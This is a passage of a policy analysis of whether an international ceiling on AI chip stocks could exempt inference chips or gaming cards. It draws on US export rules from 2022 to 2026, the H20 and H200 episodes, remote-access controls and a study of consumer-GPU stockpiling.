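Training needs much more memory than inference. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, which fits on two H100s. To train it, a developer also has to store a gradient for each weight, which measures how changing the weight would affect the error. Adam, a common method of adjusting weights, also keeps two running averages per weight. If all of these are 16-bit numbers, they take up 560 gigabytes, the memory of seven H100s. Developers often keep the averages at higher precision, which takes more memory, and they also need room for intermediate results.

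But developers can divide this data among chips, so training on chips with a small memory is still possible but takes more of them. A large memory helps with both training and inference. The H20's reported 96 gigabytes are useful for long conversations, and six H20s could hold as much data as seven H100s.

Interconnect bandwidth separates the two jobs more clearly. In the simplest form of large-scale training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different text. The groups then combine their gradients so that the copies stay identical. For the 70-billion-weight model, each group must share about 140 gigabytes of gradients at every step. Nvidia's NVLink, which connects H100s within a server at 900 gigabytes per second, could move that in well under a second. Over a 25-gigabit-per-second link, the threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, it would take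 at least 45 seconds. Groups used only for inference have no gradients to share, and the text they send out takes a few bytes per token. Scher and Thiergart propose to use this difference in bandwidth needs by restricting the links between groups of chips. That measure belongs in the same category as hardware made unable to train.

Inference can also need very fast links within a group of chips. A model too large for one chip has to be split across several, which then exchange partial results for every token. *LIMINAL* (2025), a theoretical study of how fast decode could become, lists the delay when chips synchronise as one of the main limits on speed, along with memory bandwidth, memory capacity and arithmetic. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) explains that decode usually sends small messages, so the delay before each one arrives matters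 more than bandwidth. Designers of training networks cared more about bandwidth, because gradients are large.

Makers are giving inference systems large groups of chips with fast links between them. Nvidia's GB200 system joins 72 chips through NVLink, compared with eight in a typical H200 server. According to IFP, the larger group mainly helps to serve big mixture-of-experts models quickly. These models use only some of their weights for each token, and those weights may be on any chip in the group. Most training does not need such a large NVLink group. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, an inference chip, has 2.5 terabytes per second of links to other chips, more than the B200's 1.8. An inspector therefore could not identify an inference chip by looking for weak links.

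### Number formats and software

Using fewer bits per number speeds up both training and inference, but is more likely to harm training. Training makes many tiny changes to each weight, and these may be lost to rounding when numbers have few bits. IFP wrote in December 2025 that 8 bits was the leading training format among chipmakers' newest options, although most models still used 16. Industry experts told IFP that companies were not yet training models with the extra 4-bit speed of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300.

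A B300 does about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 13,500 trillion at 4 bits. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 at 8 bits and 54,000 at 4 bits, and the export formula uses the higher number. If 4-bit arithmetic helps only inference, a ceiling measured in TPP overstates the B300's value for training by half. IFP makes the same criticism of TPP when comparing chips of different generations.

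Older chips also gain from 4-bit numbers in inference. An H200 has no 4-bit arithmetic circuits, but it can store weights at 4 bits, which halves the data it must fetch compared with 8-bit weights, and then calculate at 8 bits. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) applies a similar method to the KV cache on the H200.

Number formats are unlikely to distinguish training chips from inference chips for long. Nvidia's early research on a small model found that 4-bit training caused little loss of quality. In April 2026, Google announced that the TPU 8t, its chip for pre-training, would have built-in 4-bit arithmetic. A treaty that used 4-bit speed to identify inference chips would already misclassify the TPU 8t.

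Software can make a chip perform worse than its specifications suggest. Training requires programs that calculate gradients, synchronise thousands of chips and recover when one fails. According to McGuire, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivered only 60 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's comparable chips, although it had about 80 per cent of their TPP. IFP attributes the gap between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's partly to unreliable software. But a government can pay engineers to write better software after it has signed a treaty and bought the chips. A lack of software is therefore a weaker reason to exempt a chip than a lack of memory or arithmetic capability.

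### Chips built for inference

Amazon's Inferentia2 shows that the label "inference chip" may mean little. It has two NeuronCore-v2 processing cores, according to AWS's *Inferentia2 Architecture*. The Next Platform's *How AWS Can Undercut Nvidia With Homegrown AI Compute Engines* reports that Amazon used the same core in its first Trainium, a chip it sells for training. Inferentia2 has about a fifth of an H100's speed and two-fifths of its memory, so a buyer would need more of them than H100s for a large training run.

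In April 2026 Google split its TPU line in two, with the TPU 8t for large-scale pre-training and the TPU 8i for serving models and reinforcement learning. According to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), the 8i has 80 per cent of the 8t's peak speed, a third more memory and about a third more bandwidth. It also has three times as much SRAM, the very fast memory on the processor itself, so more of the KV cache can stay there.

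The networks differ more than the chips do. Google can link 9,600 TPU 8t chips into one unit, in a grid that suits exchanges between neighbours. An 8i unit has up to 1,024 active chips, but data can travel between any two of them in at most seven hops, compared with 16 in a grid of that size. With the 8i, Google mainly gives up some arithmetic capacity and the ability to form a single enormous cluster like the 8t's.

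The 8i can also train models. Gupta and Mugazambi write that both systems support the full AI lifecycle, and Vahdat writes in Google's announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, that both chips can run various workloads. Suppose that the 8i's 16-bit speed is a quarter of its 4-bit speed and that a training run sustains 40 per cent of the 16-bit speed. One unit of 1,024 chips would then take about 11 days to perform 10^24 operations, the draft agreement's limit on a training run. An exemption for chips sold for inference would leave that unit out of the count.

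Groq's LPU, a much more radical design, keeps a model's weights in its own SRAM, so it doesn't have to fetch them repeatedly from separate memory chips as a GPU does. But a large model has to be split across hundreds or thousands of LPUs. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) compares the arrangement to an assembly line, in which the weights stay put and only intermediate results move from chip to chip. A compiler, the program that translates the model into instructions, plans every calculation and transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the hardware spends almost no time scheduling work as it runs.

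This makes decode very fast. Nvidia reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights. But each LPU has little memory. DeepSeek's R1 has about 669 billion weights in its feed-forward layers, which Nvidia assigns to LPUs. At one byte each, these weights would fit on five H200s but would need more than 1,300 LPUs. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) adds that GPUs remain more efficient when total output matters and users can wait.

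Training would make the capacity problem worse. Storing the 560 gigabytes needed to train the 70-billion-weight model would take 1,120 LPUs, or more than four racks of 256. Each rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary memory, but storing weights there would lose the bandwidth the LPU is designed to provide. Nvidia sells the LPU only for inference, and a developer would probably have to write much of the training software from scratch.

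LPUs can still do a lot of arithmetic. ServeTheHome gives the speed of a rack as 315,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which equals the peak of about 159 H100s and is ten times the cluster limit in the draft agreement. A hundred racks would have the raw speed of almost 16,000 H100s and 12.8 terabytes of SRAM, enough to hold the weights, gradients and Adam's averages for a model with over a trillion weights. The specifications do not make training on them impossible, but experiments would be needed to find out whether it could reach a useful share of that speed.

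In 2024 Etched, a US start-up, announced Sohu, a chip with circuits designed around the transformer, the structure of nearly all current language models. Such a chip can't run models with a different structure, but it can devote more of its area to matrix arithmetic. Training a transformer also needs a lot of matrix arithmetic, so the specialisation would prevent training only if Etched left out something else that training needs, such as the means to calculate gradients.

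Some makers now divide inference between different chips. In 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX for processing long prompts. StorageReview thought the chip offered little that an ordinary Rubin GPU didn't, except perhaps faster attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. StorageReview also reports that the LPU racks appear to have replaced the CPX racks in Nvidia's plans. A chip for long prompts needs fast arithmetic, so it would count as an inference chip but have much the same strengths as a training chip.

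In Nvidia's present design, Rubin GPUs process the prompt and handle attention, while LPUs do much of the remaining work in decode. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* describes a similar division at Amazon, where Trainium3 handles prefill and Cerebras chips handle decode. A data centre used entirely for inference can therefore contain thousands of chips that are good at training. Exempting such a data centre would be far broader than exempting only its LPUs.

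### A difference of degree

Among GPUs, TPUs and Inferentia2, training and inference chips differ in degree. They use the same kinds of circuits in different proportions, and training on a weaker chip is more expensive. The H20 is an extreme case because its arithmetic is slow relative to its bandwidth, but enough H20s could do as much arithmetic per second as a large cluster of H100s.

The LPU comes closest to being a different kind of chip from those used for training. Its ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth is about one-seventieth of the H100's, and it has less than one-hundredth of the memory. Even so, the obstacles to training on it are the number of chips needed and the software, and a government could work on both. Calling it inference-only would require evidence that training on it fails in practice.

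Reinforcement learning further blurs the distinction between training and inference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, separates rollouts, in which the model produces answers, from weight updates. Rollouts are inference, and the guide finds that the H100's 8-bit arithmetic speeds them up. A developer could run rollouts on exempt chips and keep its counted chips for the updates, so the exempt chips would contribute to training without calculating gradients.

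These overlaps make it hard to write an exemption as a limit on specifications. If a treaty defined inference chips as those that balance below 250 operations per byte, the H200 would qualify and Google's TPU 8i would not. A limit of 50 would exclude the H200 and cover the LPU, but it would also cover the H20. Any chipmaker could meet it by slowing the arithmetic on an ordinary training chip.

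## Chips designed to stay under US export thresholds

Nvidia has repeatedly slowed its chips to fit legal limits since October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China. A stock limit that exempted some chips would give manufacturers the same reason to design around its definition, so these export rules are the best evidence on whether such a definition would stay effective. They are also directly relevant to inference chips, because one chip Nvidia designed for the second set of limits was slow at training but fast at producing text.

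### Slower links: the A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if its speed was at least 4,800 on a scale nearly identical to TPP and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia could therefore avoid the rule by lowering either a chip's total processing performance (TPP) or the speed of its links to other chips. It left TPP unchanged and slowed the links. The A800 was an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The H800 kept the H100's TPP of 15,824, more than three times the limit, and Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

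Slower links handicapped training only modestly. The gradients of a 70-billion-weight model take about 0.16 seconds to send over the H100's links and 0.35 seconds over the H800's. Developers can reduce the delay by sending some gradients while the chips are still calculating others. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s. According to CSET, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to believe that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, so it rewrote the criteria in October 2023. By then, IFP notes, the H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months. The new rule stopped further sales but didn't apply to the chips already in China.

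### Slower arithmetic: the H20, L20 and L2

BIS dropped the limit on bandwidth between chips, which Nvidia had just designed around, and focused on computing performance. CSET suggests that officials wanted to lower the threshold for total processing performance (TPP) from 4,800 to 1,600 because a buyer could train a large model by using more of the weaker chips. On its own, a limit of 1,600 would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards, which the government did not want to control. BIS therefore added a measure of performance density, which tends to be higher in newer designs, and made the rules depend on whether a chip was designed or marketed for data centres. Gaming cards got a looser limit, and Nvidia later made the RTX 4090D to fit it.

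The 2023 rule has two levels for data-centre chips. A chip needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. For a chip below that level, an exporter to China must apply for an expedited licence at least 25 days before shipping if the chip has a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

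The H20 does 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Its processor has an area of about 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's. So:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

Nvidia introduced the H20 alongside two smaller chips, the L20 and the L2. The table shows why none of the three needed either kind of licence.

| Clause | H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) | L20 (TPP about 1,912, density 3.1) | L2 (TPP about 1,544, density 5.2) |
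|---|---|---|---|
| Full licence: TPP 4,800 | TPP too low | TPP too low | TPP too low |
| Full licence: TPP 1,600 and density 5.92 | Density too low | Density too low | Both too low |
| Expedited licence: TPP 2,400 and density 1.6 | TPP too low by 32 | TPP too low | TPP too low |
| Expedited licence: TPP 1,600 and density 3.2 | Density too low | Density too low by about 0.1 | TPP too low by about 56 |

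The H20 is just below a TPP of 2,400, the L20 just below a density of 3.2, and the L2 just below a TPP of 1,600. Patel and colleagues reported on 9 November 2023, 23 days after BIS announced the rule, that Nvidia already had samples of all three chips and would start mass production within a month.

The density clause favours large, inefficient chips. The H20 passes because it spreads a modest amount of arithmetic over the H100's large processor. If Nvidia had got the same speed from a processor of 400 square millimetres, the density would have been 5.92 and the chip would have needed a full licence. CSET explains that the calculation includes the entire area of a modern logic chip, even its caches, so a designer can lower the density with circuits that do no arithmetic. This wastes silicon, but a maker that already produces the larger chip doesn't have to design a new one.

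BIS requires exporters to calculate TPP and density at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board, so a maker cannot avoid the thresholds by mounting several small chips on one board and declaring each separately. Exporters do not have to add up the figures for chips on different boards, however, and a data centre has thousands of boards.

Neither TPP nor density measures memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 more memory and more memory bandwidth than the H100 without bringing it closer to a threshold. Nvidia could also restore the links to 900 gigabytes per second, because BIS had dropped its limit on link speed.

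The 2023 rule still had a large effect on training. The H800 had all of the H100's arithmetic speed, but the H20 has only 15 per cent of it. Nvidia complied by making a worse training chip, as the government wanted. But the rule did not limit memory bandwidth, which matters most for decode.

### The orders of 2025

By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s worth more than $16 billion, according to IFP. China already had roughly a million. IFP urged the government to stop the shipments, arguing that officials had written the controls when inference played little part in developing advanced models. Developers had since begun using inference to generate training data and run reinforcement learning. Newer reasoning models also gave better answers when run with more computing power.

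IFP also argued that the H20 was about 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference, which fits decode in small batches but not prefill. The order of 1.3 million H20s equals about 195,000 H100s by TPP but about 1.55 million by memory bandwidth.

The H20 was below every threshold for a single chip, so IFP relied instead on a rule that bars the export of many less advanced chips to China for use in a supercomputer. That rule is based on the computing power of a whole installation. IFP calculated that the buyers could comply only by spreading the order over about 500 data centres, each with fewer than 2,700 H20s. It considered this unlikely because AI companies gain a lot from putting chips together, and it thought Tencent had probably already built a cluster over the limit.

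Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government, citing the risk of use in a supercomputer, now required a licence for the H20. The requirement also applied to other chips that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government thus used a limit on total capacity as legal grounds for stopping chips that Nvidia had designed to pass every per-chip test.

IFP also wanted a permanent rule and offered two versions. The first would restrict any data-centre AI chip packaged with the types of high-bandwidth memory that the United States already controls when sold separately. This would have covered the H20 but not the L20 or L2, which use ordinary graphics memory. The second would add memory bandwidth as a third measure alongside TPP and density. IFP preferred the second version because officials could adjust a number more easily than a definition.

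The licence requirement did not last long. Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Commerce Department reversed the ban in August 2025. The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia stopped making it at the end of that month.

### The B30A and the January 2026 rule

Once the government had shown that it could block a chip below the thresholds, Nvidia had less reason to design chips to stay under them. Its next proposal for China, the B30A, was far above the thresholds and needed the government's permission. IFP estimated that it would have half the performance of a B300, which implies a TPP of about 27,000, more than five times the 4,800 limit. The government refused permission, but on 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an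 older chip that it already sold in the United States.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The H200 still needs a licence, but officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS adopted the bandwidth measure IFP had proposed, but set the limit well above the H20's 4,000 gigabytes per second and used it in a rule that allowed more sales.

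These limits closely fit two existing chips named in the rule, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The B30A would meet the bandwidth limit, and its TPP of about 18,000 at 8 bits would also be low enough. It exceeds the TPP limit of 21,000 only because of its extra speed at 4 bits, a precision developers were not yet using for training.

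The rule also makes it hard to sell a chip designed specially for China. BIS states that the product must already have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. In addition, exports of each product to China and Macau must stay within a cap:

total TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50 per cent of total TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

Both totals count the same product, so TPP cancels out and the cap allows China one chip for every two that US customers have received. If no US customer has bought a particular version, the cap is zero. Nvidia would gain nothing by making another chip like the H20 unless it could also sell many of them in the US.

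The cap limits China's total stock of AI chips only loosely. It applies to each product separately, so a second qualifying product gets its own allowance. It rises whenever US customers buy more, and it does not depend on how many chips are already in China or how many Chinese companies make. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. A million H200s can do as much arithmetic per second as 6.7 million H20s.

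Exporters must also show that sales to China will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that officials will still presume denial if a company wants to ship the same chips to China from a third country.

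The memory limit also has a gap, because BIS counts only bandwidth to DRAM, the memory outside the processor, which includes high-bandwidth and graphics memory. The on-chip SRAM in Groq's LPU would therefore not count, although its bandwidth is 23 times the limit. The Groq 3 version, with a TPP of about 9,600, would also pass the arithmetic test.

*Nvidia cracks Beijing’s nod for H200 chip sales* (Freifeld, Cherney and Mo, March 2026) reported that Nvidia was preparing a version of the Groq chip for China. One source said the chip was neither downgraded nor made specifically for that market. Nvidia cannot sell China the Rubin chips that it pairs with LPUs in its own systems, but the source said the new variant could work with other systems. The variant might still not have qualified for the new review policy, which required products to be on the US market by January 2026.

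### Approvals and deliveries

US approval led to few deliveries for most of 2026, mainly because of Chinese import policy. In January, Beijing gave ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek preliminary approval to buy the chips, according to Freifeld and colleagues. By March, Nvidia had received enough orders to restart production. In May, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but that Nvidia had yet to deliver any. Buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

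Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing was approving imports case by case and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

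Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, even those with US licences. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

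If an H200 sells for about $25,000, the low end of the H100's price range, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, far fewer than the estimated 600,000. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the estimate is too high. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already arrived, but Chinese authorities were still holding them at the border. A stock ceiling would need to specify at what point a chip counts toward a country's total.

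Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing data that same week. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and AMD had asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved nearly 880,000. Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of the 950,000 chips it requested, and Tencent for all 150,000. The data do not identify the chips, but if all the approved chips matched the H200's speed, they would equal about 6 per cent of the world total that Epoch AI estimated in January 2026.

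How strictly BIS applied its own conditions is disputed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published in November 2026, cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff in the preceding months to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that, according to two of the three, Kessler told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections. Stanciuc's outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified the report.

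BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, so it apparently did not grant requests automatically. But the company figures run only to May and may predate much of the pressure that The Information describes. If the report is accurate, the number of H200s China could buy depended partly on one official's willingness to overrule his colleagues, so nobody could have calculated it from the published limits.

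### The case for selling

Officials and Nvidia defend the sales mainly by arguing that they help American companies compete. When it announced the January rule, BIS quoted Kessler as saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. If Chinese developers buy Nvidia's chips, Huawei and other domestic makers lose revenue and have fewer customers writing software for their products. Huang also said President Trump aimed to keep the best technology for the United States while competing for foreign markets.

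Reports about the decision suggest that White House officials also thought Huawei had nearly caught up. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited one account in which officials found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and questioned how close the rivals are. Even if the finding is right, Huawei needed 384 chips to match Nvidia's 72, more than five times as many. IFP estimated in 2025 that Huawei might have parts for only about a million 910C chips.

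Critics think the military and technological harm outweighs any commercial benefit. At a congressional hearing in January 2026, former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger said H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). IFP also argues that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each one made for China used factory capacity that could have served an American buyer. The January rule's conditions on US supply address the supply objection but not Pottinger's.

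Mast had already proposed giving Congress a say. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) describes his AI Overwatch Act, which would require the government to notify lawmakers of any sale to an adversary of a chip at least as capable as the H20. This threshold would cover the H20, which fell below the previous threshold, but a chipmaker could respond with a slightly less capable chip.

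Beijing's actions give the commercial argument some support. The Chinese government restricted H200 imports while encouraging companies to use domestic processors, which suggests that it also expected Nvidia's sales to hurt Chinese makers. But the restrictions kept sales in 2026 too low to test whether exports slow Huawei down. The argument also assumes that China will allow the purchases, which it can refuse whenever its own industry needs protection.

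Much of this dispute would matter less under a stock ceiling. US export rules affect only the chips that US law can reach, so a customer who is refused an H200 may buy from Huawei instead. A ceiling on China's total stock would count the Huawei chips too, so replacing 100 H200s with enough Huawei chips to match their speed would leave the counted stock unchanged.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in a foreign data centre. CSET identified this gap in 2023, and BIS addressed it with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (the arithmetic speed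 of about 758 H100s) to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargo.

This limit resembles a stock ceiling more than the earlier thresholds do, because it adds chips together. Halving a chip's speed lets the data centre provide twice as many chips before reaching 12 million, but the total computing power stays the same. The rule also combines the capacity of separate sites that share work over a network. It can apply to chips installed years ago if the operator starts renting them to a restricted company.

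Even so, the definition of covered chips brings back a per-chip test. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, the licence requirement applies to chips in the controlled classes. A foreign data centre equipped only with chips below the 2023 thresholds would contain no covered chips, however large it was. A limit on total TPP can therefore miss a large stock if chips below a per-chip threshold are left out of the total.

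Capacity limits also encourage operators to split capacity up. Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to check whether BIS would count the sites together, and whether they should separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Because the data-centre limit doesn't cover some diversion risks, BIS also required licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for certain US companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

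### From an export threshold to a ceiling

Nvidia's responses depended on how each rule combined its limits. In 2022 a chip had to reach every limit before the rule applied, so Nvidia lowered the one specification its customers would miss least. The January 2026 rule is harder to satisfy because a chip is ineligible if it exceeds either the arithmetic or the memory limit. Adding measures closes known gaps, but drafters have to predict which properties will matter. In 2023 BIS left out memory bandwidth, and its later definition leaves out the LPU's SRAM.

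A threshold also gives chipmakers a strong incentive to reduce a chip's speed slightly. The H20, with a density of 2.9, needed no licence at a TPP of 2,368, but at 2,400 it would have fallen in the expedited-licence band. Under a ceiling that counted every chip at its measured speed, cutting the TPP from 2,400 to 2,368 would do little more than lower the chip's contribution by 1.3 per cent. If the ceiling exempted every chip below 2,400, the incentive would return. A million chips with the H20's TPP, equal in arithmetic speed to about 150,000 H100s, would then go uncounted.

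An exemption in a treaty would probably be harder to fix than a US export rule. BIS rewrote its thresholds after a year and later stopped exports of the H20 by notifying a single company. A treaty amendment would normally need the consent of the parties, including any that had already bought large numbers of exempt chips. The manufacturer might also be in the country whose stock the treaty limits, and its government might want it to exploit the gap. In the export cases, the United States could at least threaten to refuse Nvidia its next licence.

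Borrowing a definition from export policy would create another problem, because export policy also serves commercial and diplomatic goals. A ceiling that exempted any chip the US government allowed to be sold to China would have counted the H200 in November 2025 and exempted it a few months later, although the chip had not changed. The treaty would therefore need its own technical definition and a procedure for revising it.

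A stock ceiling can cover chips that have already been sold, which is an advantage over export controls. When BIS restricted the H800, earlier buyers kept theirs. If a treaty body decided to start counting such a chip, it could add the existing units to each party's total, provided it had recorded them when they were sold.

Counting every chip by TPP would still allow a milder version of Nvidia's response to the 2023 rule, which was to design the H20. A country close to its ceiling that mainly wanted to run models would look for chips with high memory bandwidth and low TPP. The H20 has about eight times the H100's memory bandwidth per unit of TPP.

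## Training large models on consumer graphics cards

Treaty drafters want to leave gaming cards unrestricted more than any other hardware, and US export rules already treat them as a separate category. Whether a limit on AI chip stocks could safely exempt them depends on how reliably officials can tell them from data-centre chips and how much training someone could do with a large number of them.

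### How US rules separate the cards

The export rules are stricter for a chip if its maker "designed or marketed" it for use in data centres. CSET points out that other chips never need a full licence, however fast they are. Those with a TPP of 4,800 or more qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which requires only an expedited licence for sales to China.

BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* sets out the exception, which excludes only chips that are both data-centre products and in the fastest tier. According to BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, an exporter must submit the chip's TPP, its performance density, and a data sheet or similar document showing whether the maker intended the chip for data centres or consumers. Each notification may name only one consignee and one end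 user. In CSET's examples from 2023, an RTX 4090 going to China needed an expedited licence, but the same card going to Baidu's subsidiary in Vietnam or ByteDance's in Britain needed none.

The chip's maker produces most of the evidence this test relies on. Nvidia charges far more for data-centre chips, so it has a strong reason to advertise them openly. But a state-owned chipmaker could leave out the data-centre socket, advertise the chip to gamers and deliver it to a government laboratory.

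### Versions made for China

The RTX 4090 was above the 4,800 line, so Nvidia slowed it slightly and sold the result in China as the RTX 4090D. A later Chinese version, the RTX 5090D V2, also has less memory than the ordinary RTX 5090 (24 gigabytes instead of 32) and lower memory bandwidth. *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2* (Воробьев, 2026), a Russian review, found it only about 5 per cent slower in games at high resolutions. Buyers would notice the cuts mainly when they ran modern AI models.

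AI developers have bought the card anyway, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The article relays a Financial Times report that Chinese customs put the card on a list of banned goods on 15 May 2026, during President Trump's state visit. *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported three weeks later that Colorful, a Chinese manufacturer of the cards, had denied there was ever a ban. If the Financial Times is right, Beijing treated a gaming card as part of the AI chip trade while US rules still classed it as a consumer product.

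### The stockpiling study

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examines how much China could achieve by hoarding gaming cards. It dates from about 2024, judging by its support for a fiscal year 2025 budget request and its treatment of GPT-5 as a future model. Grunewald simulated card purchases up to 2035, reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts in distributed computing.

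Grunewald modelled three scenarios. In the baseline, Chinese buyers import cards legally and avoid provoking tighter controls. He thought this likely if the United States largely succeeded in holding back Chinese chipmaking and left its policy on gaming cards much as it was. In the massive-investment scenario, buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. He considered this implausible because BIS would react to imports that large, so he used it as an upper bound. In the improved-enforcement scenario, buyers can get fewer cards legally and have to smuggle some of the rest.

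A well-resourced effort could have produced a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years, by the study's estimate. Better policy and enforcement might have cut the number to about a third. Developers at the time typically trained leading models on tens of thousands of data-centre GPUs.

The cards' main attraction was their price. A top gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU and offered about three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. Grunewald estimated that data-centre GPUs would be about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025, and about five times as fast in 2035. If a data-centre GPU costs ten times as much as a gaming card and trains three times as fast, a buyer gets more than three times as much training for the same money with gaming cards, before counting electricity, servers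 and networking. If the data-centre GPU trains five times as fast, the buyer gets twice as much with gaming cards.

Grunewald concluded that such a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4 and, within five years, train a model with as much computation as he expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. It would not keep China level with the leading developers, and it would probably provide no more than a fifth of the computing power of the AI chips he expected China to make itself. He therefore thought China's interest in gaming cards would depend mainly on how well its own chip industry did, and also on how easily it could smuggle data-centre chips or rent them abroad.

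Grunewald advised BIS to keep the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, because chip designers can exploit any precise technical definition and he knew of none that was good enough. But he wanted BIS to replace the distinction eventually. He also wanted it to track where gaming cards were going, and to refuse the licence exception to blacklisted buyers and for any future card highly suitable for large AI jobs. He asked manufacturers to make the two kinds of card easier to tell apart.

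### What happened after the study

Gaming cards appear to have fallen behind data-centre chips faster than Grunewald expected. In peak 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 is 4.7 times as fast as the RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025, and a B200 is nearly 11 times as fast. The comparison is rough because his estimates were for actual training speed, which also depends on memory and networks.

China also had other sources of computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. At three to five gaming cards per H100, a stockpiler would have needed about two to three million cards to match that many H100s. Chinese companies also rented chips abroad, and from 2026 they could buy some H200s when both governments agreed.

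By November 2026 some of these routes were becoming harder to use. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a quota of 51 per cent for non-Chinese business, that racks of smuggled B300s cost up to $2.8 million, and that cards that complied with US rules were also running short.

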